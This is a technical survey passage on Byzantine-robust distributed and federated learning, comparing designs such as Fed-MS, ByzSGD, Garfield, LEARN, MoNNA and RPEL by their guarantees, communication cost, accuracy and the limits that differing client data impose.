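Fed-MS assumes that all clients are honest, and Qi and colleagues leave Byzantine clients to future work. The assumption is necessary because the servers take plain averages, so a corrupt client can choose the model that an honest server sends out. Suppose four honest clients upload the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some weight. If a fifth client uploads 46, a server that follows the protocol will send out the average, 10.

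Such a server counts as Byzantine for the clients' trimmed mean. If two servers are already Byzantine and clients trim two values from each end, one corrupt client is enough to exceed the limit. The corrupt client can also break the rule of uploading to a single server. It can upload to all ten and corrupt every average, and no trimming by the clients would help.

Random uploading makes it difficult to apply the obvious remedy, which is for servers to use a robust rule too. Suppose five of the 50 clients are corrupt and upload to every server. The 45 honest clients spread their uploads over ten servers, so each server receives an average of 4.5 honest models and five corrupt ones. The corrupt clients are only 10% of the total but have a majority on a typical server. To prevent this, servers would have to verify which clients belong to them in each round, for example by using a shared random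 seed to assign clients to servers. Otherwise, honest clients would have to upload to all servers, as in ByzSGD, and Fed-MS would no longer reduce the number of uploads.

### Filters for differing data

Synchronous ByzSGD is the more complete of the two designs because it covers Byzantine workers as well as Byzantine servers, but it assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. Its filters may still tolerate some differences. In the earlier example, hospital C's gradient was −2 while MDA returned 1, so hospital C's prediction would differ from a correct server's model by 3η, or 1.5 units, which is tiny compared with a margin of hundreds of units. The Lipschitz filter compares hospital C's gradients only with its own history, so unusual patients need not trigger it either. Hospital C would probably accept correct models, but MDA would still ignore its gradients, which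 is its main problem.

Most newer methods for handling data that differs between clients run on the server. Parsa and colleagues provide a well-developed example, using learned weights with convergence guarantees under attack. They report better results than existing methods, especially when clients' data differs greatly and many clients are malicious. However, they assume that only clients can be Byzantine. One server sends out the model, receives each client's gradient and loss, and computes the aggregate, so a Byzantine server could ignore the learned weights.

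*Reconciling Privacy and Byzantine-robustness in Federated Learning* (Wang, 2024) offers a "bidirectional defense" against malicious clients and a malicious server. The server in question is again a curious one, so the defence does not help clients recognise a false model.

The closest approach to a client-side filter for very different data comes from training without servers. *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, 2024) presents DFL-Dual, in which each client receives models from its neighbours in a network and clusters them by several distance measures. It is meant for highly dissimilar data and for cases where malicious neighbours outnumber benign ones. No majority rule can work when most neighbours are malicious, so a client needs some other basis for trust, such as its own model or data. Because every neighbour both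 trains a model and sends it out, a single filter has to handle both worker and server faults.

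## What tolerating Byzantine servers costs

Fed-MS and synchronous ByzSGD send fewer vectors than asynchronous ByzSGD. The tradeoff is that Fed-MS does not protect against corrupt clients, and synchronous ByzSGD relies on bounded message delays. A fair comparison of the designs has to consider extra machines, bytes sent, waiting time and lost accuracy separately.

### Machines and vectors

In the table below, a vector is any message the same length as the model, so it can be a model or a gradient. The last column assumes 20 workers and six servers, except in the first row, which has one server.

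| Design | Servers needed | Workers needed | Rounds per step | Vectors per step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trusted server | 1 | 2f_w + 1 | 2 | 2n_w | 40 |
| GuanYu | 3f_ps + 3 | 3f_w + 3 | 3 | 2n_w·n_ps + n_ps(n_ps − 1) | 270 |
| Asynchronous ByzSGD | 3f_ps + 2 | 3f_w + 1 | 2 | 2n_w·n_ps | 240 |
| Synchronous ByzSGD | 3f_ps + 2 | 2f_w + 1 | 2 | n_w·n_ps + n_w | 140 |
| Fed-MS | 2f_ps + 1 | Any number, all honest | 2 | n_w + n_w·n_ps | 140 |

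The rows for ByzSGD describe an ordinary step. At every T-th step the servers also exchange models, which brings the total for each version to 270 vectors. The synchronous count also assumes that workers reject no models. The first row assumes bounded delays and a rule such as MDA or the median.

Synchronous ByzSGD and Fed-MS send the same number of vectors per round. A ByzSGD worker uploads its gradient to every server and downloads one model, while a Fed-MS client uploads to one server and downloads a model from every server. A Fed-MS round contains several training steps (three in the experiments of Qi and colleagues), so Fed-MS sends fewer vectors per training step than the table's per-round count.

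To tolerate five Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server, GuanYu needs 24 machines, asynchronous ByzSGD needs 21, and synchronous ByzSGD needs 16. With a trusted server, 12 are enough. The extra workers also contribute to training by computing gradients, while the extra servers only add safety. The servers can be cheaper machines, though, because they mostly store, combine and forward vectors.

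### Bytes per step

The traffic in asynchronous ByzSGD follows directly from who talks to whom. Each of n_w workers downloads a model from each of n_ps servers and uploads a gradient to each of them, which makes 2n_w·n_ps vectors of d numbers. An exchange adds n_ps(n_ps − 1) vectors, but only once every T steps. The average per step is therefore

d · (2n_w·n_ps + n_ps(n_ps − 1)/T)

If T is large, the second term hardly matters and the traffic is of order d·n_w·n_ps. If the servers exchange models at nearly every step, the traffic is of order d·n_ps·(n_w + n_ps). El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the same two orders.

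For ResNet-50, with 89.8 megabytes per vector and 20 workers, one step takes:

| Setting | Traffic per step (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| One server | 3.6 |
| Six servers, every worker downloads every model | 21.6 |
| Additional traffic when the six servers exchange models | 2.7 |
| Six servers, every worker downloads one model | 12.6 |

Nearly all the extra traffic comes from workers communicating with six servers instead of one. Long scatter phases save little by comparison. With T = 333, exchanges between servers add an average of 8 megabytes per step, and even an exchange at every step would add only 12.5% to the traffic. Long scatter phases save more when there are about as many servers as workers. If each of the seven hospitals runs one of each, an exchange at every step adds 50%.

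Tolerating the first Byzantine server adds the most traffic. Asynchronous ByzSGD needs five servers for that, so traffic is five times that of a single server with the same workers. Tolerating a second Byzantine server raises the factor to eight.

### Six times the traffic, but not six times the wait

Total traffic is a poor guide to speed, because the servers send and receive in parallel. If every machine has a link of 10 gigabits per second in each direction, a single server needs 1.4 seconds to send ResNet-50 to 20 workers and another 1.4 seconds to receive their gradients. With six servers, each server's link carries the same load. Each worker now receives six vectors and sends six, which takes 0.4 seconds each way and can happen while the servers are busy. If the switches between the machines can carry the load, six servers take no longer than one. An exchange adds about 0.4 seconds.

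By the same count, synchronous ByzSGD should be faster than a single server. Its six servers share the downloads, so each sends about three models instead of 20, and the two rounds together take about 1.7 seconds instead of 2.9.

With a single server at hospital A, each of the other hospitals sends and receives 90 megabytes per step. Putting a server at every hospital raises that to about 1.1 gigabytes, 12 times as much. But at 1 gigabit per second, communication takes about 8.6 seconds per step in both designs, because hospital A's link already carried that much traffic when it had the only server.

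The wait also depends on slow machines. Suppose each of 20 workers is slow in 5% of steps, independently of the others. A server that waits for all 20 gradients waits for a slow worker in 64% of steps. A server that allows for five Byzantine workers waits for only 15 gradients, so slow workers delay it in about one step in 3,000, but it discards a quarter of the gradients the workers computed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that waiting for slow machines is why asynchronous ByzSGD slows down when an operator allows for fewer Byzantine machines. However, in their test with ten servers, allowing for more Byzantine servers made training slightly slower, so the effect is probably small among fast, similar machines.

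### ByzSGD's measured slowdown

The measurements are less favourable than the count of bytes per link. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran ByzSGD on Grid5000, a French research cluster, with up to 20 workers and six servers. Each machine had two ten-core processors, two 10-gigabit network connections and no graphics processor. With no attack taking place, they compared ByzSGD with ordinary TensorFlow on models with 80,000 to 63 million parameters.

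The best-known result is an overhead of about 32%. TensorFlow took 268 seconds to train CifarNet to 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 354. The overhead depends on the target accuracy. ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5% lower than TensorFlow's, so it never reaches some accuracy levels that TensorFlow does. The overhead also depends on the model and the batch size. CifarNet is only 6.7 megabytes, and with batches of 250 examples the workers spend much of each step computing. The overhead was more visible with batches of 100.

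Throughput, the number of updates per second, shows a wider range over the different models:

| Version | Throughput overhead | Time per update, relative to TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 24% to 176% | 1.2 to 2.8 times |
| Asynchronous | 28% to 220% | 1.3 to 3.2 times |

Overheads above 100% must refer to extra time, since throughput cannot fall by more than 100%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not break these ranges down by model. They report that the synchronous version completed up to 70% more updates per second than the asynchronous one, with a larger gain for larger models. But the two worst cases differ by only 16%, so they cannot both come from the model with the largest gain.

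Synchronous ByzSGD was slower than TensorFlow in every case, although its busiest link should carry less traffic than TensorFlow's, so bandwidth can't explain the whole overhead. Some of it must come from the filters, waiting and the software.

### Garfield's comparison of three architectures

Guerraoui and colleagues designed their library, Garfield, partly to measure these costs separately. It runs on both TensorFlow and PyTorch and supports three architectures:

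- one trusted server that applies a robust rule to the workers' gradients
- several servers, fewer than a third of which may be Byzantine, that also exchange and combine their models at every step
- no servers at all, with every machine acting as both worker and server

They compared these with the ordinary, unprotected frameworks and with a simple protocol that tolerates only crashes. Workers in this protocol send their gradients to several servers, which average them. The workers download the model from one main server and switch to the next if that server stops responding. Tolerating f crashes takes only f + 1 servers.

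The tests used two set-ups. The TensorFlow runs used processors like those in the ByzSGD tests, with 18 workers (three possibly Byzantine), six servers (one possibly Byzantine) and batches of 32. They assumed an asynchronous network and combined gradients with Bulyan, which applies another robust rule several times and then averages the values nearest the median. The PyTorch runs used machines with two graphics processors each, with ten workers (three possibly Byzantine), three servers (one possibly Byzantine) and batches of 100. They assumed a synchronous network and combined gradients with Multi-Krum. The six models ranged from a 0.3-megabyte digit classifier to VGG, a 491-megabyte image classifier.

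The table shows how much extra time each design took per update, compared with the unprotected framework. Each range covers the different models.

| Design | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Crash tolerance only | 83% to 537% | 7% to 286% |
| Byzantine workers, trusted server | 69% to 492% | 5% to 219% |
| Byzantine workers and servers | 88% to 544% | 14% to 292% |
| No servers | 161% to 1,135% | 24% to 429% |

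Most of the slowdown occurs even with a trusted server. Like LiuBei, Garfield doesn't use TensorFlow's shared computation graph, so it must convert each vector to another format before sending it. Guerraoui and colleagues found the overhead of these conversions "non-negligible". Comparing Garfield with unprotected TensorFlow therefore measures the slowdown from this design choice as well as from the extra servers.

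Guerraoui and colleagues report a 53% overhead for protecting against Byzantine servers, on top of protecting against Byzantine workers. This is probably the largest difference for any one model, as their other results suggest a lower figure. In the worst cases on GPUs, the design with several servers took 3.92 times as long as the unprotected framework, and the design with a trusted server took 3.19 times as long, a difference of 23%. For ResNet-50 on CPUs, allowing for one Byzantine server increased communication time by 42% and overall overhead by 33%.

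The runs on graphics processors, however, had only three servers, although Garfield's condition requires four to tolerate one Byzantine server. As the earlier example of equivocation showed, one Byzantine server can keep the parameters of two correct servers apart indefinitely. ByzSGD would require five servers, and the workers would then send two thirds more gradients than with three. If the 53% comes from these runs, it may be too low for a system that meets ByzSGD's requirements.

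Crash tolerance is the more useful comparison for an operator who would replicate the server anyway. Tolerating Byzantine machines took 1% to 42% longer than tolerating crashes on ordinary processors, and at most 22% longer on graphics processors. (In the text, these figures describe the design with a trusted server, but that design was faster than crash tolerance, so they presumably belong to the one with several servers.) The small difference makes sense because the crash-tolerant protocol already sends every gradient to every server. Byzantine tolerance adds only the extra downloads and exchanges, and more servers for the same f.

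When Guerraoui and colleagues added workers in their tests, the relative slowdown with several servers stayed almost constant. Adding servers to tolerate more Byzantine ones reduced throughput by less than half. Only the design without servers failed to scale, because the number of messages it sends grows with the square of the number of machines.

### Why the robust rule is a small part of the cost

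In Garfield's breakdown for ResNet-50, communication caused between 75% and 86% of the overhead and robust aggregation less than 11%. Sending a number across a network takes far longer than aggregating it, because a rule such as the median only reads each number and does a few comparisons, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of coordinates at once.

Guerraoui and colleagues timed the aggregation rules on vectors of ten million numbers. Averaging fewer than 15 vectors took about 8 milliseconds, and the median took almost as little. At the same rate, aggregating ResNet-50 gradients would take about 20 milliseconds, while receiving 14 of them takes a second at 10 gigabits per second. Both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so their ratio should be similar for larger models.

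Computation can matter more as the number of workers grows, however. Krum and MDA compare every pair of gradients, so their computation grows with the square of the number of workers. MDA also has to search through subsets of the gradients. With 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and a quorum of 15, there are 3,003 subsets. With 100 workers, 33 of them Byzantine, and a quorum of 67, there are about 10¹⁹, far too many to check one by one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that MDA's exponential growth matters little because training is limited by the network. That is reasonable for the 20 workers they tested, but a large system with many Byzantine workers would need a more efficient search or another rule. Xie and colleagues point out that the median's computation grows only linearly with the number of workers.

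### Accuracy

Compared with unprotected PyTorch, Garfield's designs lost up to 10% in final accuracy when training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but almost nothing with CifarNet. The crash-tolerant protocol lost no accuracy with either model, because its servers average all the gradients they receive. Replicating the servers therefore does not reduce accuracy by itself. Guerraoui and colleagues attribute the loss to the robust rules and, in some cases, to differences between the servers' models. The loss was largest when they combined an asynchronous network with the design that has no servers.

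They do not report separately how much accuracy is lost by protecting the servers, but other results suggest the loss is small. Without an attack, Fed-MS was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning, even though its clients filter the servers' models. ByzSGD's accuracy hardly changed with T, so drift between servers does not seem to have reduced it. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from robust aggregation of gradients, which an operator with a trusted server also needs.

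In a short test with real attacks, one of 11 workers and one of three servers sent either random vectors or reversed vectors multiplied by 100. The design with several servers trained CifarNet normally, whereas the crash-tolerant protocol, which is more accurate when nobody attacks, failed to learn.

### Models with billions of parameters

The largest model in these tests, VGG, has 129 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has more than 3,000 times as many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that training it requires each worker to transfer 812 gigabytes of gradients per batch in each direction, or 131 gigabytes per second if a batch takes 6.2 seconds. A "worker" here is a whole group of accelerators that holds one copy of the model.

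With six servers, each worker would send and receive 4.9 terabytes per batch, or about 790 gigabytes per second in each direction. With 20 such workers, each server would handle 2.6 terabytes per second in each direction, and the total traffic would be 195 terabytes per step, compared with 32 terabytes with one server. Memory is less of a problem, because a worker can compute the coordinate-wise median one block of parameters at a time without storing several complete models.

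Even a single server is unrealistic at this scale. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* explains that a parameter server eventually cannot handle the load as workers are added, so most large systems use All-Reduce, in which the machines average their gradients among themselves. In one version, each machine sends an amount of data proportional to d, however many machines there are. Such a system has no parameter servers to upgrade, so adopting Byzantine-tolerant ones would mean returning to a slower architecture.

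Large models also require treating a group of accelerators as one machine. *Agora* (2026) explains that a model too large for one accelerator's memory has to be split across many, which advance together, so one slow or failed device stalls the run. Similarly, one Byzantine accelerator can corrupt everything its group sends. If each accelerator had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, a group of 16 would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one corrupt accelerator. A limit of one third on Byzantine workers can therefore be exceeded when far fewer than a third of the accelerators are corrupt.

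Guerraoui and colleagues found that the relative overhead stopped growing beyond a certain model size, because all designs then spend most of their time on communication. The relative overhead might therefore be similar for language models, but nobody seems to have measured Byzantine-tolerant replicated servers on models with billions of parameters and published the results.

### Splitting the model across servers

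Operators often split a model across several servers, a practice called sharding, so that each server handles only part of the traffic. Six servers that each hold a sixth of ResNet-50 send and receive 3.6 gigabytes per step in total, the same as a single server. But each part then exists on only one server, so a Byzantine server can write arbitrary values to its sixth of the model. Replication makes the system safer, but the same six servers cannot provide its full protection and the full speed of sharding at once.

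An operator with more servers can both split the model and replicate each part. Suppose 30 servers form six groups of five, and each group holds a sixth of the model. Total traffic is 18 gigabytes per step, but it is spread over so many servers that communication takes about 0.7 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, compared with 2.9 seconds for one server. This arrangement is less resilient than 30 servers that all hold the complete model, which would tolerate nine Byzantine servers. Each group tolerates only one, so an attacker who controls two in the same group can defeat it.

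The proof that exchanges bring the servers together still holds when the model is sharded across groups of servers, because it treats each coordinate separately. Whether gradient aggregation can be sharded as easily depends on the rule. Xie and colleagues note that the coordinate-wise median needs no extra communication between servers that hold different parts, whereas Krum does. MDA also needs it because, like Krum, it uses distances between whole vectors. Each group could compute the distances for its own part, and the groups could then add them up. For 15 gradients, this would add negligible traffic, only 105 numbers per server. But the groups would also have to agree on which 15 gradients to use, and Byzantine servers could report false distances. If each group instead applied MDA to its own part, the noise condition would have to hold for every part separately.

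### Compressing gradients and models

Garfield sends complete, uncompressed vectors. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) shows how much compression can reduce traffic with a single server and Byzantine workers. For a model with 7,850 parameters, each honest worker uploads 957 numbers per step, 12% of the full vector, which cuts its uploads over 2,000 steps from 120 to 15 mebibytes. The server still sends the complete model at each step, so total traffic per worker falls only from about 240 to 135 mebibytes. With two workers sending reversed gradients, the compressed version reached a higher accuracy than the uncompressed one but ended further from the minimum of its objective.

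In asynchronous ByzSGD, the same upload rate would reduce ResNet-50's traffic from 21.6 to 12.1 gigabytes per step, and nearly all of the remaining traffic would be downloads. In synchronous ByzSGD, where each worker downloads one model, it would reduce traffic from 12.6 to 3.1 gigabytes per step, which is less than training with a single server uses without compression. These savings are calculated rather than measured, and ByzSGD's proof does not cover compressed gradients.

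But compression can add noise. Suppose each worker keeps a random 12% of its coordinates and scales them up so that the vector is right on average. The resulting error is typically √(1/0.12 − 1) ≈ 2.7 times the gradient's length. MDA's limit in the earlier example with 18 workers was 0.8, so compression would break the guarantee even if the gradients were otherwise exact. If all workers use a shared seed to keep the same random coordinates, the correct gradients stay comparable and this problem largely disappears. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) focuses on combining compression with Byzantine robustness.

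Rounding models is safer. If every correct server rounds each parameter to the nearest multiple of 0.001, no correct value moves by more than 0.0005, so the median stays within 0.0005 of the range of the correct values. The drift may never reach zero, but rounding adds at most 0.001 to the gap in each coordinate at each exchange. Sending 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would halve the traffic in both directions.

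### Communicating less often

Servers can exchange models with each other less often, which ByzSGD's analysis allows within its limit on T, but as shown above this saves few bytes. Having workers take many training steps on their own before they contact the servers would save far more.

Recent work on training language models over slow networks relies on the second kind. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) considers a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 32 machines connected at 2.9 gigabytes per second. If the machines synchronise at every step, communication takes almost four times as long as the 0.44 seconds of computation. Synchronising every 100 steps reduces communication to a small fraction of the computation time. *DiLoCoX* (2025) targets models with more than 100 billion parameters and reports a 357-fold gain in training speed.

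*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares intervals for training a language model on two machines. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steps between synchronisations | Traffic (gigabytes) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 34.1 |
| 128 | 94 | 35.4 |
| 512 | 23.6 | 36.4 |

Increasing the interval from 128 to 512 steps cuts traffic by a factor of four, as expected. Increasing it from 1 to 128 cuts traffic more than 2,000-fold, so something else must also differ between those two runs. Quality drops modestly in both cases. All of these figures come from training without attacks.

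Replicated servers would still be slow in the 32-machine example. Each server would need 58 seconds to receive 32 updates and send 32 models. Even if this happened only once every 100 steps, it would add an average of 0.58 seconds per step, which is more than the computation takes. A single server would need as long, so the delay comes from every worker exchanging data with the same machine, and sharding would reduce it.

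Local training could make robust aggregation easier by reducing the noise relative to the useful part of each worker's update. If a worker adds up 100 gradients that point in roughly the same direction, the useful part grows 100-fold but independent noise grows only tenfold, much as if the worker had used a batch 100 times as large. But this works only while the gradient changes little over those steps, and it doesn't reduce differences between workers' data. A false model that reaches a worker also spoils 100 training steps instead of one. The proofs for GuanYu and ByzSGD don't cover local training, because they require a new gradient from the workers at every step.

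The Fed-MS proof covers both Byzantine servers and local training, but only for honest clients and strongly convex losses. Qi and colleagues tested only three local steps. The error terms due to Byzantine servers and local training grow with the square of the number of local steps, so they would be more than 1,000 times as large at 100 steps. No one appears to have tested whether a large model can be trained despite both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers while communicating once every 100 steps.

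## From replicated servers to learning without servers

One machine can be both a server and a worker. In the hospital consortium, each of the seven hospitals already runs one server and one worker. Each could instead run a single machine, called a peer, that trains on the hospital's own data, keeps its own copy of the model and combines the vectors it receives from the other hospitals.

### Every machine as both server and worker

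With peers, GuanYu's three rounds per step become two. GuanYu's workers hold no model, so they begin each step by collecting models from the servers. Peers can skip that round:

1. Each peer computes a gradient at its own model and sends it to all the others. It waits for a quorum of gradients, combines them with a robust rule and updates its model.
2. Each peer sends its updated model to all the others, waits for a quorum of models and combines those too.

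Much of the earlier theory carries over, including quorums of at most n − f vectors, robust aggregation and the exchange of models to reduce drift. There is now a single limit f, because an attacker who breaks into hospital A controls both its gradients and its model. Peers also have an advantage over servers, because a correct peer can trust its own gradient and judge the others' gradients against it.

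Traffic grows much faster without a server, however. With n peers, the two exchanges take 2n(n − 1) vectors per step, which is 84 for seven hospitals and 19,800 for 100 peers. For ResNet-50, 100 peers would send about 1.8 terabytes per step, while one server with 100 workers needs 200 vectors, or 18 gigabytes. Garfield's design without servers failed to scale for this reason.

Differing data are a harder problem, and ByzSGD's proof does not cover them. If hospitals each train on their own patients' data, their gradients differ however large the batches are, so a Byzantine peer's harmful gradients can pass for honest ones. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020; NeurIPS 2021) addresses this setting without servers or a bound on message delays, and it allows non-convex losses.

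### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reduce the whole problem to one subtask, averaging agreement. Let h = n − f be the number of correct peers, let x̄ be the average of their starting vectors, and let Δ(x) be the largest distance between any two of those vectors. A protocol solves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N it receives as input, the correct peers finish with vectors y that satisfy

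Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x)/2ᴺ and ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · Δ(x)

whatever the Byzantine peers do. (For a randomised protocol, the squared versions need to hold only on average.) The peers can get as close together as they like by choosing a larger N, but C must stay the same.

The condition on the average is necessary because correct hospitals can agree on a value within the range of their own gradients and still be misled. Suppose five correct hospitals have the gradients −1, −1, −1, 2 and 2, which average 0.2, and two Byzantine hospitals both send a value v between −1 and 2. If every hospital receives all seven values, the median is v. The correct hospitals agree on a value within their own range, but the attacker chose it. If v is −1, they all update the model in the direction that increases their average loss.

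Classical approximate agreement would accept any of these outcomes, but averaging agreement limits the shift an attacker can cause to C times the spread. Here the attacker can shift the result by up to 1.8, which is 0.6 times the spread of 3, so C must be at least 0.6.

### Why learning and averaging agreement are equivalent

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define success in learning with a similar constant, C. Let K be the largest difference between two correct peers' true gradients at the same model, which measures how much their data differ. An algorithm solves C-collaborative learning if, for any δ > 0, it can bring the correct peers' models within about δ of each other, at a point where the gradient of their average loss has norm at most (1 + δ) · C · K.

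Their algorithm, LEARN, uses averaging agreement to learn. All peers start from the same model. At step t, they compute gradients and run averaging agreement on them with N = ⌈log₂ t⌉, which leaves the results at most 1/t times as far apart as the original gradients. Each peer then updates its model, and the peers run averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, which halves the remaining drift. At the end, they use a shared random seed to pick a step and return their models from it.

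LEARN uses a constant learning rate, so differing gradients would keep pushing the models apart if the peers did not first agree on the gradients. With that agreement, the proof shows that the squared drift between models falls at least as fast as 1/t². The batch size grows with t, so noise fades and the spread of the gradients approaches K. The average model therefore follows the true gradient with an error of about C · K, and keeps improving until the gradient's norm is about C · K.

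The converse is simpler. Suppose that some algorithm can learn, and that the peers want to average the vectors x₁, …, x_h. Each correct peer j takes ½‖θ − xⱼ‖² as its loss, whose gradient is θ − xⱼ. Two peers' gradients always differ by the distance between their vectors, so K = Δ(x). The gradient of the average loss is θ − x̄, so any model θ where this gradient is small is close to the average. The learning algorithm therefore solves averaging agreement with almost the same C, and any limit on averaging agreement is also a limit on learning.

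If all peers draw their data from the same distribution, K is zero and they can skip the agreement on gradients. Each peer then updates with its own gradient, and the peers need only one averaging agreement per step, on their models. For this case, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes as small as the operator wants. Growing batches thus avoid the contradiction in ByzSGD's theorem, whose proof required the gradient to stay above a fixed threshold.

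### Two ways to agree on an average

One solution is to repeat MDA. Each peer sends out its vector, waits for q vectors, replaces its own with the average of the q − f that are closest to one another, and starts again. With q = n − f, each repetition multiplies the largest distance by at most 4f/(n − 2f), which is below 1 only if n ≥ 6f + 1.

With six peers and f = 1, MDA can get stuck. Suppose that the correct peers hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The network delays one of the 1s, so a peer at −1 receives −1, −1, 0 and 1, plus −1.99 from the Byzantine peer. The four values closest together are −1.99, −1, −1 and 0, so the peer moves only to their average, −0.9975. The Byzantine peer sends 1.99 to the peers at 1, which barely move either. By sending values closer to −2 and 2, it can make their progress arbitrarily slow.

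The other solution needs only 3f + 1 peers, the fewest possible. It uses Abraham and colleagues' technique of reliable broadcast and witnesses, so any two correct peers have at least n − f vectors in common. Each peer then takes the trimmed mean, discarding f values from each end. Each repetition multiplies the gap in every coordinate by at most f/(n − 2f), which is ⅔ for seven hospitals, two of which may be Byzantine. If message delays have a known bound, MDA needs only 4f + 1 peers and the trimmed mean needs only 2f + 1.

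Agreeing on gradients takes many rounds of communication. MDA with seven hospitals and f = 1 needs 35 rounds for the gradients at step 1,000 and four more for the models, according to the published formula. Each round sends 42 vectors, so the step takes 1,638 vectors, or 147 gigabytes for ResNet-50. With a single server at one of the hospitals, the step would take 12 vectors.

The measured slowdowns are smaller than this suggests. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared their algorithms with peers that average each other's updates, using ten machines and f = 1. With MDA, training was at most 1.7 times slower in the version for identically distributed data, and nearly three times as much in the version for differing data. With reliable broadcast and the trimmed mean, training was a little over ten times slower for identically distributed data and twice that for differing data. The slowdown for differing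 data should increase as training continues, because the number of rounds rises with log t. In a separate run with seven machines, ResNet-18's progress on CIFAR-10 was close to the baseline's. None of these runs included an attack.

### The limit that differing data impose

No algorithm can make C arbitrarily small on an asynchronous network. Suppose there are seven hospitals, one of them Byzantine, and each waits for six values. Four correct hospitals hold 0 and two hold 1, so the correct average is ⅓. The Byzantine hospital also reports 0, and the network delays one of the 1s. Each correct hospital that holds 0 then has five 0s and one 1. It can't rule out that the 1 is false and every correct hospital holds 0, so it must answer 0. The hospitals that hold 1 have to move close to the others, so all the correct hospitals end near 0, about a third of the spread away from the correct average.

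In general, C must be at least 2f/h, or f/h if delays have a known bound. By the equivalence, no asynchronous method can guarantee a gradient shorter than about (2f/h) · K. The attacker delays one minority's messages and makes another minority look Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the lower bound holds even with a trusted server. They also warn that filtering outliers may discard minorities with very different views. Hospital C's patients would be such a minority in the consortium.

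MDA comes close to this limit when Byzantine peers are rare, but the trimmed mean stays well above it. The formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give these values of C:

| Peers (n) | Byzantine (f) | Lower limit | MDA | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.80 | No guarantee | 3.58 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.22 |

A value above 1 is a weak guarantee. If a hospital trains alone until its own gradient is zero, the gradient of the average loss at its model has length at most K, because no two hospitals' gradients differ by more than K. So for seven hospitals, the proofs guarantee less about the average loss than training alone does. They do guarantee a common model, which separate training can't provide, and actual results may be much better than these worst-case figures.

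### Fewer gradients with momentum

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, introduced MoNNA, an algorithm that avoids LEARN's growing batches. Each peer updates its model with momentum, a running average of its past gradients, and sends only the resulting model. It then waits for n − f models, including its own, discards the f farthest from its own and averages the rest. For example, a hospital whose value is 1.0 might receive 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and a false 9. With f = 1, it drops the 9 and moves to 1.1. This takes far less computation than MDA, because a peer compares the models only with its own.

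With at least 11f peers, one exchange of models per step is enough. Each peer then computes about 1 + f times as many gradients to reach a given accuracy as it would without faults. With 22 peers and f = 2, each computes three times as many, about a seventh of what it would need if it trained alone. More exchanges per step lower the requirement to more than 5f peers but raise the factor from 1 + f to (1 + f)². In either case, differences between the peers' data leave an unavoidable error.

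Farhadkhani and colleagues compared MoNNA and LEARN on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, three of them Byzantine. The Byzantine peers used one of four attacks, and their messages always arrived first. MoNNA nearly matched training without faults under every attack, while LEARN stayed near 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. LEARN also computed 2,001,000 gradients per peer, compared with MoNNA's 100,000, because its batch grew by one example at each of the 2,000 steps. The comparison is more informative about practice than about the theorem, because MoNNA used one exchange per step, for which its proof requires 33 peers to tolerate three Byzantine ones.

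### Asking a few random peers

In MoNNA, every peer still sends its model to every other peer. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) reduces this traffic with RPEL, in which each peer requests models from only s random peers at each step and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Because peers accept only models they request, a Byzantine peer can't push false models to everyone. For a fixed share of Byzantine peers, s only has to grow with log n, so total messages grow with n log n instead of n².

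With 20 peers, three of them Byzantine, training reached nearly 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each peer requested models from six others, about the same as when each requested them from all 19. Requesting six reduces the number of models sent per step from 380 to 120.

The danger is an unlucky sample with a Byzantine majority. In a simulation of 100,000 peers, 10% of them Byzantine, El Mrini and colleagues found that samples of 30 kept a correct majority for every correct peer over 200 steps. A direct calculation is slightly less reassuring. It puts the chance of at least one bad sample in such a run at about 6.5%, though asking 40 peers would lower it to about 0.04%. (The paper also mentions 80,000 honest peers in this simulation. If 20% were Byzantine, one would expect hundreds of bad samples, so 10% must be the right figure.)

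The convergence proof also needs more than a correct majority. It requires a robust rule with κ below ⅙, where κ is the error measure described at the start. No rule has κ below f/(n − 2f), so fewer than an eighth of the models in any sample may be Byzantine. In the experiments, the worst samples were expected to contain 38% to 44% Byzantine models. Keeping every sample below an eighth in the simulated network would take several thousand peers per sample instead of 30. That is still far fewer than 100,000, but it means the support for such small samples comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

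RPEL also assumes that peers sample uniformly from everyone. Seven hospitals can do this with a fixed list. In large networks where peers come and go, they learn about each other through gossip, which an attacker can distort. *AUPE* (2026) describes such an attack on BRAHMS, a protocol for choosing random peers. Byzantine machines flood a victim with their own addresses, so the victim contacts them more often and correct peers less often, and gradually becomes less visible to correct peers. If this raised the Byzantine share of the victim's samples from 10% to 30%, a victim sampling 30 peers per step would have about a 72% chance of drawing a Byzantine majority at least once in 200 steps.

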